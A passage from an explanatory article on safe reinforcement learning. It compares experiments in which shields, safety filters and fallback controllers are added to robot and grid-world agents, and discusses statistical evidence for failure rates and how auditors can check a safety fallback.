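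These limits apply to one trained agent under the test conditions. They are much weaker evidence about the training method, because each training run is a single trial. If three runs all produce a safe agent, up to 63 per cent of future runs could still produce an unsafe one. The figure is 45 per cent for five runs and 26 per cent for ten. Steps within an episode are not independent trials, because a robot that is safe at one step is usually safe at the next.

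Comparing two agents takes even more trials. If integration halved the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, engineers would need about 47,000 trials of each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If neither agent fails in a few hundred trials, engineers learn almost nothing about which is safer.

A proof can replace these trials only as far as its assumptions hold. The rollout filter that Oh and colleagues tested in Safety Gymnasium had no violations, but it used a perfect model of the simulated car. That result doesn't show how accurate a model of a real car would be.

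The same problem affects algorithms that learn which actions are safe. Some add a safety margin to an action's average cost, based on how much the observed costs vary. If an action has caused no harm in 50 trials, the costs don't vary and the margin could shrink to zero. But an action that causes harm 5.8 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of causing none in 50 trials. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves that a reliable test needs an extra margin even when every observation is identical.

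### What recent comparisons include

The table covers five experiments: the simulated drone (Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues), the touchdown game (*Turning Safety into Competence*), a navigation task (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025, *CBF-RL*), the walking robots (Daneshmand and colleagues), and two grid worlds (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*).

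| Experiment | No fallback | Fallback added after training | Fallback in training | Deeper changes | Fallback removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Override penalty | Yes |
| Touchdown game | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| Navigation | Yes | No | Yes | Safety penalty | Yes |
| Walking robots | Yes | No | Yes | Penalty, gradient, value estimates, imitation | Yes |
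| Grid worlds | Yes | No | Yes | Masked policy | No |

None of the main results includes a random agent with the fallback.

Pranger and Könighofer's paper introduces TempestPy, a toolkit that adds shields to standard reinforcement learning software. For every action in every state, it calculates the *risk*, which is the probability of eventually breaking the safety rule if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, it allows the least risky one.

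In the first grid world, an agent had to reach a goal near lava, on tiles where it might slip. The researchers trained shielded agents with thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent, and an unshielded agent, five times each. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely touched the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In the second grid world, an adversary patrolled the grid. The shielded agent, with a threshold of 0, quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught and earned little.

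This is good evidence that the shield works, but weaker evidence about learning. If the agent starts in a safe position, a shield with a threshold of 0 prevents every catch, whatever the agent proposes, so a random agent would do equally well on that measure. The shields also had exact models, which the toolkit generated from the grid worlds.

The missing tests would be easy to add. The toolkit can also build shields that correct actions after the agent has chosen them. An engineer could put such a shield around an agent trained without a shield, or around one that acts at random. Another test could use a shield built from a model that underestimates the chance of slipping.

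In the navigation experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested each version in 1,000 random layouts. A robot trained with only the filter succeeded in 98.8 per cent of layouts with the filter and 38.7 per cent without it. A robot that never had a filter succeeded in 51.4 per cent. Nobody tested this robot with the filter, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 98.8 per cent came from training with it.

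When tested without the filter, a robot trained with both the filter and a safety penalty succeeded in 92.7 per cent of trials, compared with 91.9 per cent for one trained with the penalty alone. That difference is smaller than the random variation expected in 1,000 trials. When the robot's motion was randomly disturbed, the rates were 91.7 and 87.6 per cent, a clearer advantage for training with the filter.

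The experiment with walking robots comes closest to the ideal design. A fixed controller took over whenever a robot moved too far from standing upright. The agents with the controller each used a version of PPO but treated the controller's steps differently. One recorded the proposed actions, as at depth 2, and another also subtracted a penalty of 1. SafeExplorer left the controller's steps out of the policy gradient and calculated the value of each takeover from its actual outcome. It also trained the policy to imitate the controller only where the recovery had succeeded.

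The table shows averages over ten runs on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose controller often failed.

| Training | Falls during training | Reward late in training | Reward without the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 37,600 | 259 | 299 |
| Proposed actions recorded | 51,987 | 76 | 83 |
| Proposed actions and penalty | 55,202 | 70 | 70 |
| SafeExplorer | 866 | 2,698 | 3,124 |

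The strongest evidence that deeper integration can matter comes from Ant, a simulated robot. Simply training with the fallback was worse than having none, but integrating it more deeply worked much better. Most of the gain seems to have come from imitating successful recoveries, since versions without this step reached the target reward in at most two of ten runs. On another simulated robot, training with a very poor controller produced about three times as many falls as ordinary PPO.

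The experiment also shows how much results can vary between batches of training runs. On a robot with a reliable controller, the calculated takeover values seemed to raise the reward from 1,982 to 3,870 over five runs. In a batch of ten runs, the same version averaged only 2,608. Its advantage also disappeared when the researchers switched off the controller.

### Can anyone check the result?

With a wrapper, an auditor can examine the fallback without understanding the policy. TempestPy automatically generates models as readable text that lists the regions of the grid and the chance of slipping on each tile. An auditor can check these against the real environment and recalculate every risk. As with Simplex, the check remains valid if the engineers retrain the policy.

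If a single network handles both safety and the task, any update that improves task performance could also change how the agent responds to danger. The engineers may then have to repeat their 30,000 trials for every new version. When a supplier keeps its policy secret, outside testing may be the only option, and GS and colleagues designed their method for this situation.

Reading a trained policy is not yet a good substitute. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) points out that a saved network comes with no explanation of what it learned, and that a training log proves only that training took place. Liu extracted simple rules from eight networks trained on the same task. On average, two networks shared about 56 per cent of their combined rules, yet they chose the same action in only 51.4 per cent of new situations, no better than chance. The experiments used two simple control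 tasks with no safety rules, but they suggest that a reviewer who approves the rules extracted from one version of a policy learns little about how the next version will behave.

Integration can preserve the separate check. An override penalty leaves the fallback unchanged, and gradients can pass through a filter without altering it. Zhang and colleagues keep the filter and the task policy in separate networks, so an auditor could freeze the filter and test it alone. Its parameters would be no easier to interpret than the policy's, however.

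Engineers can therefore keep the fallback as a wrapper after training, however deeply they integrate it into training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing the filter even after training with a penalty, and Daneshmand and colleagues treat their controller as permanent. In the navigation task, keeping the filter raised the success rate of the robot trained with both filter and penalty from 92.7 to 99.0 per cent.

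To keep the auditor's check valid, the engineers need to freeze the version of the fallback that the auditor approved. Unless a proof covers every possible proposal, they also need to test that version with each new policy, because the policy may have learned to exploit the filter's errors.
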